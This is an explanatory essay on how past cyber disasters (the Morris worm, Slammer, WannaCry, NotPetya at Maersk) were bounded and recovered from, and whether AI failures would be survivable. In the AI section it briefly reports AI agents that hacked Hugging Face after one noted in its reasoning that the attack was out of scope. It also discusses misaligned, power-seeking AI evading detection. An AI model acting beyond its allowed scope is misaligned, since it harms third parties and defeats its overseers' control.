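# Why major cyber catastrophes have been survivable, and whether AI failures would be

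## What it means to survive a failure

Computer security, the protection of computers, networks and data against attack, error and misuse, often fails. In May 2021 criminals hit Colonial Pipeline, the largest oil pipeline in the United States, with ransomware, malicious code that encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can sell back the key. The pipeline was down for five days before it ran again. In *What everyone misses when it comes to cyber attacks*, Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker who researches cyber losses at the University of Kent, compares that outage with the war in Ukraine, where he notes that physical damage put several wind farms out of action for months.

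In much larger incidents, too, a great deal stopped working, people repaired it, and the economy carried on. Some people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now argue from this record. They think computer security can tolerate failures only because they can be repaired, and that AI may one day fail in a way that can't be. Judging their argument requires knowing what "recovered" means in the cyber cases and what made the recoveries possible.

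### Bounded, reversible, recoverable, survivable

A failure is *bounded* if its damage stops well short of everything it could in principle have reached. If a malicious program could have infected a million machines but infected only ten thousand, the failure was bounded, no matter how badly it damaged those ten thousand.

A loss is *reversible* if someone can undo it, as when a technician restores an encrypted file from a backup. Johansmeyer (2024), in *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes*, applies the word to whole events, to mean how easy the damage is to undo. That usage works well for comparing a hacked power grid with one flattened by a hurricane, but less well for describing a single incident, which usually includes both reversible and irreversible losses.

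A failure is *recoverable* if the system works again afterwards, even if some losses remain. A failure is *survivable* if people can still respond, repair and correct the cause after the damage has happened. The comparison with AI depends on whether people would keep that ability.

Suppose attackers use a stolen password to enter the network of a firm with a thousand computers. They copy the customer database, then encrypt the files on six hundred machines before an administrator cuts the network. Within two weeks the firm has restored nearly everything from backups, except a few days' work that hadn't been backed up. This failure was bounded, because four hundred machines escaped. Most of the encryption damage was reversible, but the loss of those days' work and the theft were not. The firm can't delete the attackers' copy of the database, and if it pays them to delete it, it can't check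 that they did. The failure as a whole was still recoverable, because the firm is trading again. It was also survivable, because the firm kept the staff, money and authority it needs to find out how the attackers got in and to change how people log in.

Packet Storm's *This company paid a ransom demand. Hackers leaked its data anyway* describes an unnamed organisation that restored its systems from backups with outside help. It had also paid a ransom, but a group called BlackMatter leaked its data a few weeks later. Although the leak was permanent, the organisation's accounts still got multi-factor authentication after an audit, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

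If the imaginary firm restores its files but leaves the stolen password working, it has recovered without learning anything, and the attackers can come back next month. If the attackers also encrypt the backups and the firm goes bankrupt, it has not survived, but its customers can go to a competitor and other firms can read about the case and fix their own logins. Whether a failure is survivable therefore depends on whose survival is meant. The comparison with AI concerns society as a whole, which can survive a failure that ruins its immediate victims.

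### What security protects

The firm got its files back but not its secrets, and the whole security field distinguishes between these two kinds of loss. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides the aims of security into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Its *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004) defines confidentiality as preserving authorised restrictions on who may see and disclose information, and integrity as guarding against its improper modification or destruction. It defines a loss of availability as "the disruption of access to or use of information or an information system," as quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records.

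Lost availability is usually the easiest of these to restore, because the owner controls the remedy. The owner needs time, machines, and a known-good copy, meaning a copy of the data or software that the failure did not reach and that can be trusted for restoring. Often there is nothing physical to rebuild. Johansmeyer cites the 2015 cyber attack on Ukraine's power grid, which cut power to 230,000 people for six hours at most. By contrast, Hurricane Ida in 2021 left 1.1 million people in Louisiana without power for more than a week, because crews had to replace more than 22,000 poles and over 5,000 transformers.

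Without a known-good copy, an outage can turn into permanent destruction. Even when recovery is possible, it doesn't make up for lost time. A hospital that regains its records on Friday cannot undo the delay for patients who needed treatment on Tuesday.

Integrity is harder to restore. An owner who finds that an intruder has been altering account balances must first work out which entries are false and when the tampering began, because every backup made after that date also contains false entries. But a correct version may still exist, and if so, the owner can recover it.

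An organisation cannot undo a breach of confidentiality by restoring data, because its own data are still there and the thief keeps a copy. In a report covered by Krebs on Security (2020), Coveware, a company that handles ransomware cases, noted that nobody can take a decryption key back from a victim who has received it, whereas a thief with stolen data can demand a second payment at any time. Cyber Compliance Watch, summarising NIST's guidance on data breaches, likewise distinguishes breaches of confidentiality, which nobody can undo, from problems of integrity. After a theft, an organisation can only reduce the consequences, for instance by cancelling stolen credentials.

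### Has there been a cyber catastrophe?

Whether a catastrophe has already happened depends on how the word is defined. An expert panel of the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) recognised that no universal definition exists, because the meaning depends on context and risk tolerance.

James Lewis, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy institute in Washington, wrote in CSIS's *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* (2020) that a catastrophe must produce "damaging mass effect, including casualties and destruction." The California wildfires and Covid-19 meet this high standard, but no cyberattack does, and Lewis counted 25 years without a cyber catastrophe. He also wrote that nobody had ever died from a cyberattack, a claim that needs checking against later cases.

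Johansmeyer borrowed his definition from insurers, who use "catastrophe" to mean a large loss spread over many policyholders. *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (Johansmeyer, 2026) notes that the United States has about 70 such property catastrophes a year, and most of them are not very serious. For cyber events, he requires a significant number of victims and economic losses above $800 million. In 2024 he counted 21 such events since 1998, and in *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) he counted 24.

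Johansmeyer acknowledges that the threshold is "seemingly arbitrary". A rounder figure of $1 billion would have excluded two events, and with so few to study he wanted to keep them. Only ten would remain if he had set the threshold at the loss from NotPetya, a destructive attack that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in 2017. The requirement of many victims matters as much as the size of the loss. It excludes the 2017 breach at Equifax, which Johansmeyer puts at $1.4 billion, because only one company was hit. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 meets the requirement, though it had no attacker. Johansmeyer's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* attributes the outage to a system error and counts it for its economic effect.

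"There has never been a cyber catastrophe" and "there have been two dozen" are both defensible descriptions of the same history. Lewis and Johansmeyer hardly disagree about the facts. Johansmeyer calls Lewis's definition strict but the spirit of his claim "unimpeachable", and finds no cyber attack that changed society.

Neither definition measures survivability. Society came through the wildfires and the pandemic that Lewis gives as examples, so a cyberattack could meet his definition and still be survivable. Johansmeyer counts victims and dollars, but two events with the same losses could differ in whether anyone can undo the harm. Whichever definition is used, both records support the claim that no cyber failure so far has left society unable to respond, repair the damage and correct the cause.

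### The argument about AI

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions over many steps with little human direction. It might write and run programs, send messages or operate other software. The agent is built around a model, which consists of its weights, a file of learned numbers that anyone with access can copy. Theft of the weights is therefore a permanent loss of confidentiality, like the theft of a customer database, but it also gives the thief a working system.

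*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes alignment as ensuring that AI systems "do what we want them to do" and continue to do so as they become more capable. A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. This can happen because the developers specified the wrong aim or because the system learned a different aim from the one they specified. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) observes that a misaligned system may do no damage, while an aligned one may do some by accident. He mentions a recent case that did involve damage, in which agents run by the AI company OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent wrote in its reasoning that such an attack was outside the intended scope, but carried on. Loss of control is a further step, in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system.

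Roman Yampolskiy, a researcher in AI safety and security, contrasted cybersecurity with existential risk in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*). When somebody hacks your account, he said, you get a new password and a new credit card and "you move on", but with a risk to humanity's existence, "you only get one chance". *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks such interviews down into numbered premises, lists this difference as a factual premise of his case. Yampolskiy concludes that controlling a superintelligence (a system superior to all humans in every domain) is impossible in the long run, because it would require software with no bugs for a century or more.

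A more modest argument uses the same contrast without requiring perfection. It relies on the idea of a managed problem, which is never solved but stays tolerable through repeated detection, repair and improvement.

1. Security failures keep happening, and no method ends them.
2. Living with repeated failure is reasonable only if each failure leaves people able to repair and learn.
3. Cyber failures have met that condition, because of identifiable limits on the damage.
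4. Some failures of advanced AI would not meet it.

The conclusion is that those AI failures cannot be left to the method that has worked for security.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry research body, calls cyber incidents "a persistent feature of the modern risk landscape." The premise also has theoretical support in a result Großmann cites, that no general procedure can decide every non-trivial property of sufficiently expressive programs. Engineers can prove things about small or restricted programs, but no tool will certify all software as safe.

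Premise 2 is a judgement about what is reasonable to tolerate, and its standard may be too low, because a long run of survivable failures could add up to something worse than any one of them. *Cyber-hacks are eroding our economy* (Politics Home, 2026) compares cyber risk to coastal erosion, with each incident wearing away a little more of the economy's digital foundations.

The most important part of premise 3 is the causal claim that follows "because". The American Academy of Actuaries asks readers to imagine a past ransomware attack spreading a bit faster or reaching a broader range of systems. If luck limited the damage, the good record is weak evidence that future failures will be survivable. Lewis thinks it was more than luck, arguing that most attackers lack the skill for mass destruction, that capable states fear retaliation, and that people in modern economies quickly repair what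 breaks. Of these reasons, only the capacity for repair depends on the defenders. The other two are facts about human attackers and may not apply to a capable AI agent.

Most of the disagreement is over premise 4. Lex Fridman, the interviewer, objected that getting a system to do something unintended is a long way from getting it to hurt billions of people. Yampolskiy replied that damage grows with capability, and that today's systems do limited harm when they fail because they aren't capable of more. His reply explains how failures could become more harmful, but it doesn't show that one would get past every chance to stop it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that experts are split over whether people would detect a misaligned AI before it had gained the upper hand. The paper also cites a 2023 survey in which forty percent of AI researchers saw at least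 an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Such a system would not necessarily succeed. If people caught it early, the failure might be as survivable as earlier ones, though the premise requires only that some failures not be survivable.

Großmann thinks AI safety is an ongoing challenge that nobody can settle for good. He criticises the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants AI development to stop until someone has solved alignment, for waiting on a solution that may never come. His position seems to support treating AI as a managed problem, but it makes the conclusion more awkward. If he and premise 4 are both right, developers can neither rule out some AI failures in advance nor count on repairing them afterwards. Their remaining option is to limit beforehand the damage such a failure could do, and the cyber record shows which limits have worked against a different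 kind of failure.

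## How far a failure spreads, from the Morris worm to WannaCry

The damage a failure does depends partly on its reach, the share of exposed systems it affects before it stops or someone stops it. Worms show this most clearly because they copy themselves from machine to machine without human help. A worm's reach depends on how many systems share the flaw it exploits, whether it can contact them, and how fast it spreads relative to how fast people respond.

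A worm's author can choose its payload, meaning what it does to a machine it infects, independently of how it spreads. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, by Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, classifies payloads separately from how worms find targets and travel between them. Witty, a worm of March 2004, overwrote parts of its victims' disks, but Colleen Shannon and David Moore counted only about 12,000 infected machines. Slammer had infected more than six times as many the year before without destroying anything on them.

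### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a program began copying itself across the Internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers, many of them at universities and research laboratories. Robert T. Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, had written it. In *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, Spafford calls it "the first major network-wide attack on computer systems".

The worm broke into computers in several ways, which Spafford (1991), who found it on machines at Purdue, his own university, describes in *The Internet Worm Incident*. Many computers ran a mail program with a testing feature left on, which let a stranger send commands in place of an address. Another program, which looked up information about users, accepted more text than it had room for, and the overflow let the sender take control. The worm also guessed passwords, trying users' own names, a list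 of 432 words and then the computer's spelling dictionary. At some sites this kind of guessing quickly broke more than half the passwords. Finally, the worm exploited lists of trusted machines, whose users could log in without a password.

These routes worked only on some computers. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), from the auditing arm of the US Congress, cites an estimate that three-quarters of the machines on the network ran some version of the Unix operating system. But the worm could run on only two types of machine, the VAX and the Sun-3. At the University of Pennsylvania it made 210 attempts in twelve hours without finding one susceptible computer. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), the account by the team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), concludes that "diversity is good", because most machines on the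 network were never in danger. The military also kept its classified systems physically apart from the Internet, so the worm never reached them.

Morris had included a check to keep the worm from repeatedly infecting the same machine. Each new copy looked for another already running there. If it found one, one of the two would shut down. But one copy in seven skipped the check and kept running, possibly so that defenders couldn't kill the worm with a decoy. Spafford thinks this rule was probably the main reason machines filled up with copies. Eichin and Rochlis also found timing errors. Copies that arrived within a few seconds of each other could fail to detect one another, and a copy that was due to quit kept guessing passwords before it did. At the University of Utah, one machine's load (roughly the number of processes waiting for a turn) reached 100, when fewer than 10 was normal for that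 time of night.

The overloading did most of the harm, but it also exposed the worm. Eichin and Rochlis consider the reinfection flaw critical to the worm's failure, because administrators noticed the overloaded machines and fought back. A better-written worm might have spread unnoticed for much longer.

Nobody knows how many machines the Morris worm infected. The usual figure of 6,000 goes back to a television interview at MIT on the Thursday night. Staff told a Boston camera crew that the Internet had 60,000 hosts and estimated that the worm had infected 10 percent of MIT's 2,000. Eichin and Rochlis admit that the percentage was "a pure guess". Reporters then applied it to the whole Internet, and some left out where the number had come from. GAO objects that other sites did not have the same proportion of vulnerable machines as MIT, and cites a Harvard researcher who asked users across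 the network and arrived at 1,000 to 3,000. These estimates put the worm's reach at about 2 to 10 percent of the Internet.

The cost is even less certain. The Harvard researcher estimated it at between $100,000 and $10 million, but the low end must be too low, because two government laboratories, NASA's Ames Research Center and Lawrence Livermore, together reported losses of $172,500.

The response was fast but disorderly. By early Thursday morning people at MIT and the University of California, Berkeley had captured copies of the worm, and less than twelve hours after its discovery Berkeley published interim steps to halt it. These included a repair to the mail program, but that afternoon Purdue found the worm back on machines with the repaired version. A Berkeley researcher had worked out the attack on the lookup program at about eight that morning, but his message went unread for more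 than twelve hours. The MIT team finished translating the worm back into readable code at five on Friday morning, and Berkeley finished four hours later. Spafford based his analysis in *The Internet Worm Program* on two independent reconstructions. By Friday evening most sites had removed the worm.

Many administrators had disconnected their sites from the network, which kept out the worm but also the fixes sent over the same network. At 3:34 on Thursday morning Andy Sudduth of Harvard, whom Morris had phoned, posted an anonymous warning with three ways to stop the worm. The message sat for about twenty hours on a relay machine that was offline for most of the crisis. MIT and Berkeley never disconnected, and Eichin and Rochlis say this allowed the two groups to work together. They also note that every site that made real progress in understanding the worm had the Unix source code, so its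 staff could read and repair the software themselves.

GAO found that users hadn't known how to report the worm or to whom. Within about two weeks, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which had built the Internet's first network, founded the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) to coordinate responses to future incidents. CERT had five people at Carnegie Mellon University and more than a hundred specialists on call, but no authority to make anyone follow its advice. Fixing the two software holes the worm had exploited took longer than removing it. More than a month later, several vendors had reportedly still not supplied patches.

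The worm did not delete or alter data, and it did not pass on the passwords it guessed. GAO's experts said that a slightly enhanced version could have erased files, or stayed hidden for weeks while changing them. The MIT team kept its reconstructed code private because it worried that somebody might add "a new, destructive line or two" and release it again. The defenders had stopped the worm from spreading further, but they were not the reason it did so little damage to each machine.

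### Too fast for people

In 1988 people had hours to respond. A simple model shows when they would have no time at all:

di/dt = K·i(1−i)

Here i is the infected share of the vulnerable machines and t is time. K is the contact rate, the number of vulnerable machines that each infected machine finds per unit of time at the outset. The factor i appears because every infected machine searches for new victims. The factor (1−i) appears because more and more of the machines they find already have the worm. If the infected share starts at i₀, the solution is

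i(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/i₀ − 1)·e^(−Kt))

*How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, by Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, derives a logistic model of how a worm infects machines from data on Code Red, which spread in July 2001. Infections grow exponentially at first, with a doubling time of ln 2/K, where K is the number of vulnerable machines each infected machine compromises per unit of time at the start. Growth is fastest when half the vulnerable machines are infected, then levels off as fewer are left to infect.

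Slammer appeared on 25 January 2003 and exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software. David Moore and colleagues, in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), found that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds during the first minute, and that the worm infected at least 75,000 in all. That doubling time gives K = 0.693/8.5, or about 0.082 per second. Starting from a single machine, the model predicts that Slammer would have infected half the vulnerable machines after 2 minutes 18 seconds and 90 percent after 2 minutes 45 seconds.

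In reality it took about ten minutes to reach 90 percent. The model ignores congestion, but the copies sent out so much traffic that they clogged the connections they needed to spread. The difference hardly mattered to defenders, because nobody can diagnose a new worm, write instructions and get administrators around the world to follow them in ten minutes.

The model also gives a rough estimate of how slowly a worm must spread for people to respond in time. A worm takes about sixteen doublings to spread from one machine to half of 75,000. If defenders need twelve hours to publish a first remedy, as Berkeley did in 1988, they will publish it before the worm reaches that point only if its doubling time is longer than about 44 minutes. The doubling time would have to be longer still to allow time for installing the remedy. Moore and colleagues put Code Red's doubling time at about 37 minutes.

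The number of machines that share a flaw affects how fast a worm spreads as well as how far. Slammer picked its targets at random from the roughly 4.3 billion (2³²) possible IPv4 addresses. The initial growth rate of such a worm is K = s·N/2³², where N is the number of vulnerable machines and s is the number of addresses each infected machine tries per second. Slammer's growth implies that s was about 4,700. With half as many vulnerable machines, more of those tries would have missed, and the doubling time would have been twice as long, at 17 seconds.

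A software monoculture, in which many systems run the same software, therefore gives a worm that searches at random more victims and helps it find them sooner. Breaking up the monoculture reduces both advantages, though not equally. Halving the number of vulnerable machines would have halved the number of Slammer's victims, but it would have given defenders only two more minutes before half of the remaining vulnerable machines were infected, which is too little time to respond.

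Slammer was mild because it carried no destructive payload. It stayed only in a machine's working memory, so a restart removed it, and a patch kept it from coming back. Its traffic still caused disruptions, including cancelled flights and cash machine outages. Moore and colleagues warned that a malicious payload would probably have made the effects far more severe. Defenders could not have prevented that once the worm was loose, because it had reached nearly every vulnerable machine before they understood what was happening.

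### WannaCry and the unregistered address

WannaCry was a worm that carried ransomware. It began encrypting files on 12 May 2017 and spread to 150 countries, and an article from the American Academy of Actuaries cites an estimated total cost of about $8 billion. The article attributes the worm's potency to a monoculture, since countless organisations used Windows and shared the same flaw. Microsoft had issued a patch two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

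Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, stopped most of the spread that same day. Each copy of WannaCry first tried to contact a long, meaningless web address that nobody had registered, and shut down if it got a response. Hutchins saw the address in the code and registered it about seven hours after the first infections. After that, new copies that could reach the address shut down before encrypting anything. Registering the address did not recover files that WannaCry had already encrypted.

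The check was part of the worm's design, but its creators may not have intended it to stop the worm from spreading. Hutchins thought it was a clumsy way to detect analysis laboratories, which often simulate a reply from any address a program tries to contact. If he was right, registering the address made every copy behave as if it were being studied. Defensive work was partly responsible for stopping the worm, because Hutchins routinely registered such addresses to track infected machines. But he did not know that registering this one would stop the worm, as he later acknowledged.

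Finding WannaCry's kill switch was mostly luck, although it took an experienced person to stumble on it. The protection it gave was also fragile. The attackers could have left out the kill switch by deleting a few lines of code, and altered copies without a working one appeared within days. But Microsoft's patch protected every machine that had it, whatever the attackers put in their code.

### The worst-case worm

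Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson had already asked what a worm could do if its author made no such mistakes. Bekker (2004), in *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion*, says their paper, *A Worst-Case Worm*, tried to work out how seriously society should take the threat and how much to invest in defending against it. They imagined the worst plausible attack on the United States, using services common to Windows computers.

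According to Bradner (2004), the imagined worm could infect as many as 50 million computers far faster than antivirus makers could react. It would carry different attacks for different vendors' systems. If it infected a laptop, it would leave the machine working until the owner reconnected it to a network. An employee could therefore carry the worm past a company's firewall, which blocks unwanted connections from outside.

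The payload was much more destructive than anything in the real cases. One defence the researchers proposed was to change a setting on each computer's main circuit board so that software could not rewrite its BIOS, the built-in program that starts the machine (*Worst-Case Worm Could Rack Up $50 Billion In U.S. Damages*, ISN mailing list). If a worm ruins the BIOS, the computer won't start, so even with a good backup, somebody has to repair or replace hardware before restoring anything.

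Donelan (2004), in *Worst cast worm damage estimates*, gives the resulting range as $52 billion to $103 billion. The low end is roughly $1,000 for each of 50 million machines, a plausible figure for a wrecked office computer and the work lost with it. The estimate counted damage to home computers as zero. Bradner reports that Stuart Staniford, who had written about fast worms with both researchers, thought the damage could be "substantially larger".

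Donelan had the opposite doubt. He pointed out that some people rebuild their Windows computers a few times a year anyway, so companies may already have budgeted for much of the cost. I think how this affects the scenario depends on timing, because a company can keep working while it rebuilds a few machines at a time, but not if it loses them all on the same morning. Routine rebuilding also wouldn't fix a ruined BIOS.

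Weaver and Paxson believed the defences of 2004 were inadequate against such an attack. No worm has since wrecked machines on anything like that scale, and there are several possible reasons.

Diversity protected most of the Internet in 1988, but it explains little about the years just after the estimate, when Windows ran on the great majority of office computers. Patching may explain more. Several people had told Berkeley about the mail program's testing feature before Morris used it, and Microsoft had published a patch for Slammer's flaw six months before the worm appeared. In both cases, as with WannaCry, people already knew how to close the hole, but too many machines still had it. Automatic updates address that problem, but they can't help against a flaw that the vendor hasn't discovered, and they give a single supplier a direct route into millions of machines.

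Firewalls became much more common at about the same time. In August 2004 Microsoft released an update to Windows XP that switched on a firewall by default and pressed users to accept automatic updates. A firewall on each machine blocks random probing like Slammer's and makes an infected laptop less dangerous to other machines on its network.

These defences did not stop large worms altogether. Conficker appeared in November 2008, a few weeks after Microsoft patched the flaw it used, and still infected millions of Windows computers. Its operators did very little with them. If they had wanted to destroy those machines, patches and firewalls would not have stopped them, since the worm was already inside. Lack of motive must therefore be a large part of why worms have not done more damage. Criminals make money from working computers, by sending spam through them or selling their owners the key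 to encrypted files, so they gain nothing by destroying them.

That protection lasts only while everyone capable of such an attack has the same incentives. In June 2017, less than seven weeks after WannaCry, NotPetya combined a worm with a wiper, malicious code that permanently destroys data.

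## How NotPetya's victims restored their systems

A company can't buy back files that a wiper has destroyed. It has to rebuild its systems from whatever the attack missed, which requires a clean copy of its data and software, a way to verify it, and working hardware. Because rebuilding takes days or weeks, its staff also have to be able to keep working in the meantime, on paper if necessary. The shipping company A.P. Møller-Maersk, one of NotPetya's largest victims, still had a copy of the directory its whole network depended on only because a power cut had taken one server offline before the attack.

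### A wiper posing as ransomware

NotPetya got into companies through their tax software. About a million businesses in Ukraine, some 80 percent of the total, filed their returns with a program called M.E.Doc. According to the Columbia University case study *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), the attackers reportedly stole a password from an employee of M.E.Doc's Ukrainian developer and exploited a server that nobody had updated for four years. They then hid backdoors (secret ways in) inside the program's updates, which customers installed themselves. On 27 June 2017 they released NotPetya through those backdoors.

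NotPetya used two tools to spread inside a company's network. Hackers had stolen the first, EternalBlue, from the US National Security Agency and leaked it, and WannaCry had also used it. Microsoft had already patched the flaw it exploited, but a company that had patched nearly all its computers could still lose them. NotPetya could get in through one unpatched computer, where the second tool, Mimikatz, searched the memory for passwords. With an administrator's password, NotPetya could then spread to patched computers too, as Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva explain in *Pirates without Borders* (2020).

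Infected computers showed a ransom demand, but paying was useless because the attackers had built no way to track the decryption codes. By 4 July they had collected only about $10,000. Minárik, in *NotPetya (2017)*, treats the crude payment system as a sign that the ransom was a cover story. Steinberg and colleagues write that nobody could ever retrieve the data, but Adam Banks, Maersk's security chief at the time, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* that Microsoft did break the encryption. It could do so only one device at a time, he says, which was no use to a company with tens of thousands of them.

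The American and British governments publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, as Meyer reported in *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’* (2018). Crosignani and colleagues attribute the attack to hackers in the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Russia denied it. The intended victims were in Ukraine. Crosignani and colleagues call the wider spread inadvertent, while Steinberg and colleagues think Russia also wanted to punish foreign companies for doing business in Ukraine. NotPetya also hit the Russian state companies Rosneft and Gazprom, so the attackers did not have much control over where it went.

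The usual figure for the total damage is $10 billion, which Steinberg and colleagues trace to a White House assessment. That figure is plausible, but no public accounts add up to it. The Irregular Warfare Initiative, a forum on unconventional conflict, totaled the losses that companies had reported publicly and got $4.9 billion, assuming that companies reporting nothing had lost little. That assumption may be wrong, because Andrew Powell, who took over security at Maersk a year after the attack, said that NotPetya had hit two big American companies harder than Maersk, though he declined to name them. The Loop's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* traces the estimate for Ukraine, 0.5 percent of national income or about $560 million, to what the finance minister called his "boldest assumption", with no published method behind it.

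### Seven minutes at Maersk

Maersk ran 76 ports and about 800 ships, nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity. NotPetya reached it through a computer in its Odessa office that had M.E.Doc installed. Some of the company's servers still ran Windows 2000, which Microsoft no longer supported, and technical managers had warned that the network needed more internal barriers. They had planned and budgeted for a redesign, but the improvements didn't count towards their executives' pay, and Maersk never carried it out.

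Powell said in 2019 that "within seven minutes, most of the damage was done," according to Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms*. The Daily Swig's *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate in 2017* reports from the same talk that the network was crippled in seven minutes and most of the damage was done within an hour. Disconnecting the network took about two hours according to Steinberg and colleagues, and six to eight according to Banks. By any of these accounts, Maersk's staff reacted too late to save most of the machines. Only eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked.

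At 17 of the 76 ports, crane operators could no longer load or unload ships. Customers couldn't book shipments online. Trucks queued at the gates while port staff looked for temporary power for refrigerated containers.

The worst loss, though less visible, was of domain controllers, the servers that check who is logging in to a Windows network and control which systems they may use. Domain controllers work from Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of an organisation's users, computers and permissions. Without one, a technician can restore a booking server and its data, but staff can't log in to it in the normal way.

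Maersk kept its roughly 150 domain controllers synchronised so that technicians could restore any one from the others. NotPetya destroyed every one that was connected. Powell said it had been built specifically to wipe out online backups, and that "we thought we had nothing to restart the network with." The company did have backups of most other servers. According to Infosecurity Magazine, NotPetya had not infected the mainframes, the central storage or the machines that ran Linux instead of Windows. A mix of systems had protected the Internet in the same way in 1988, but Maersk's protection was incomplete because the index to its backups had been on an infected server.

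In Steinberg and colleagues' account, staff at the recovery centre in England telephoned hundreds of colleagues around the world until they found one intact domain controller, in Ghana. A power cut had taken that office off the network before NotPetya arrived. The office's Internet connection was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried the drive to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew it to England. Banks and Powell both say the surviving machine was in Lagos, and the handover in Nigeria may explain the difference.

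The power cut also gave Maersk a reason to think this copy was clean, because a machine that was switched off during the attack could not have caught NotPetya. It could still have had an earlier intruder on it, since the attackers had been inside M.E.Doc's updates before they released anything. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Detecting and mitigating Active Directory compromises*, anyone who controls Active Directory gains privileged access to every system and user it manages. A company that restores a directory with an intruder's account in it may therefore give the intruder access to its new network too. This was less of a worry with NotPetya because the damage was obvious immediately, which gave victims a date to work backwards from that they would not have had with a quiet intruder.

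### Why 150 copies were not enough

Losing nearly every copy at once is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent safeguards. A small calculation shows why adding more copies of the same kind does little to prevent it.

Suppose a company keeps three copies of its directory, and each has a probability of 0.1 of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the probability of losing all three in that year is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Now suppose that a fifth of each copy's failures come from events that destroy all the copies together. Those events have a probability of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The other 0.08 of each copy's failure probability is still independent, which gives

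P(all three fail) ≈ 0.02 + 0.08³ ≈ 0.0205

The company now expects to lose everything about once in 50 years instead of once in 1,000. Almost all of that risk comes from the shared events, so adding more copies would barely reduce it. With 150 copies, the second term would disappear and the annual probability would still be 0.02.

Unplugging one of the three copies helps far more. If the shared events can't reach that copy, the company loses everything only when it and both connected copies fail. Both connected copies fail with a probability of about 0.02 + 0.08² = 0.026, and the offline copy fails with a probability of 0.1, so the chance of losing everything is about 0.0026. This is roughly an eighth of the earlier risk, and the company doesn't need to buy another machine.

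The numbers are invented, but Maersk's arrangement had the same weakness. Synchronised controllers protect well against one server breaking down, which is how servers usually fail. But Maersk's all ran Windows on one connected network, so the same program could destroy them all. An attacker can also make the shared fraction much larger than a fifth by deliberately targeting the backups. Powell later advised investing in offline backups, because a state's best weapons "will take out everything you have online."

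### The rebuild

Maersk's technicians prepared one fresh Windows installation and put it on every computer instead of cleaning the infected ones. Banks believes this saved eight to ten days compared with waiting for antivirus companies to produce a remedy. Maersk planned to send the installation to its offices around the world on USB sticks, but no shop had enough of them. It instead used the networks of Microsoft, IBM and the consulting firm Deloitte to send the installation to those companies' local offices, where people copied it onto sticks. Employees bought laptops in high street shops. About 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM joined Maersk's technical staff of 2,000, and sales staff learned to set up PCs.

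Jim Hagemann Snabe, Maersk's chairman, said the company installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, a job he would normally expect to take six months. Shepherd quotes him in *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. Powell gives a figure of 49,000 laptops destroyed, which need not conflict with Snabe's count of PCs installed.

Maersk's recovery continued beyond the first ten days. Restoring Active Directory took nine of those days, which Powell thought far too long. He said a company should aim for 24 hours, because it can't repair anything else until Active Directory is working. The systems at the shipping terminals took two weeks to fix, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017). Steinberg and colleagues put full recovery at nearly two months, and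 Banks at three. In August, Maersk told investors in its *Interim report Q2 2017* (2017) that "all recoverable applications" were running again, which leaves open whether some were not recoverable. Recovery was also slow at FedEx's subsidiary TNT, which was still using manual processes in its operations and customer service six weeks after the attack, according to Crosignani and colleagues.

Meanwhile, Maersk's employees took bookings through WhatsApp and their personal Gmail accounts and kept records on paper. They no longer knew what was in the containers and had to check them by hand, and they were particularly concerned about time-sensitive medicines. Yet Shepherd reports that volume fell by only about 20 percent. Maersk could work this way because NotPetya had not damaged its ships or cranes and the company kept full control of its vessels throughout. A business whose product exists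 only on its computers would have been able to do much less without them.

Maersk's annual report, quoted in FreshPlaza's *Maersk experiences increasing turnover on growing container market*, put the cost of the attack at $250 million to $300 million. Crosignani and colleagues understand this to include lost revenue. Banks said in 2025 that the attack and recovery had cost $700 million, excluding lost revenue, and some Maersk staff had reportedly suspected earlier that the official number was too low. The gap is too large to come from counting the same costs differently. Perhaps Banks included Maersk's later spending on better systems. Steinberg and colleagues report that management approved "practically every security feature" its technical staff asked for, including multi-factor authentication and a company-wide upgrade to Windows 10.

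### Losses at other companies

Maersk's figures leave out what its customers lost while their goods were in the wrong place. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the Federal Reserve Board, tried to measure such losses. They used company filings and more than 4,500 newspaper articles to identify eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that NotPetya had hit directly, including Maersk, FedEx and the drug maker Merck. They then used a database of trading relationships to find 233 customers and 320 suppliers of those eight.

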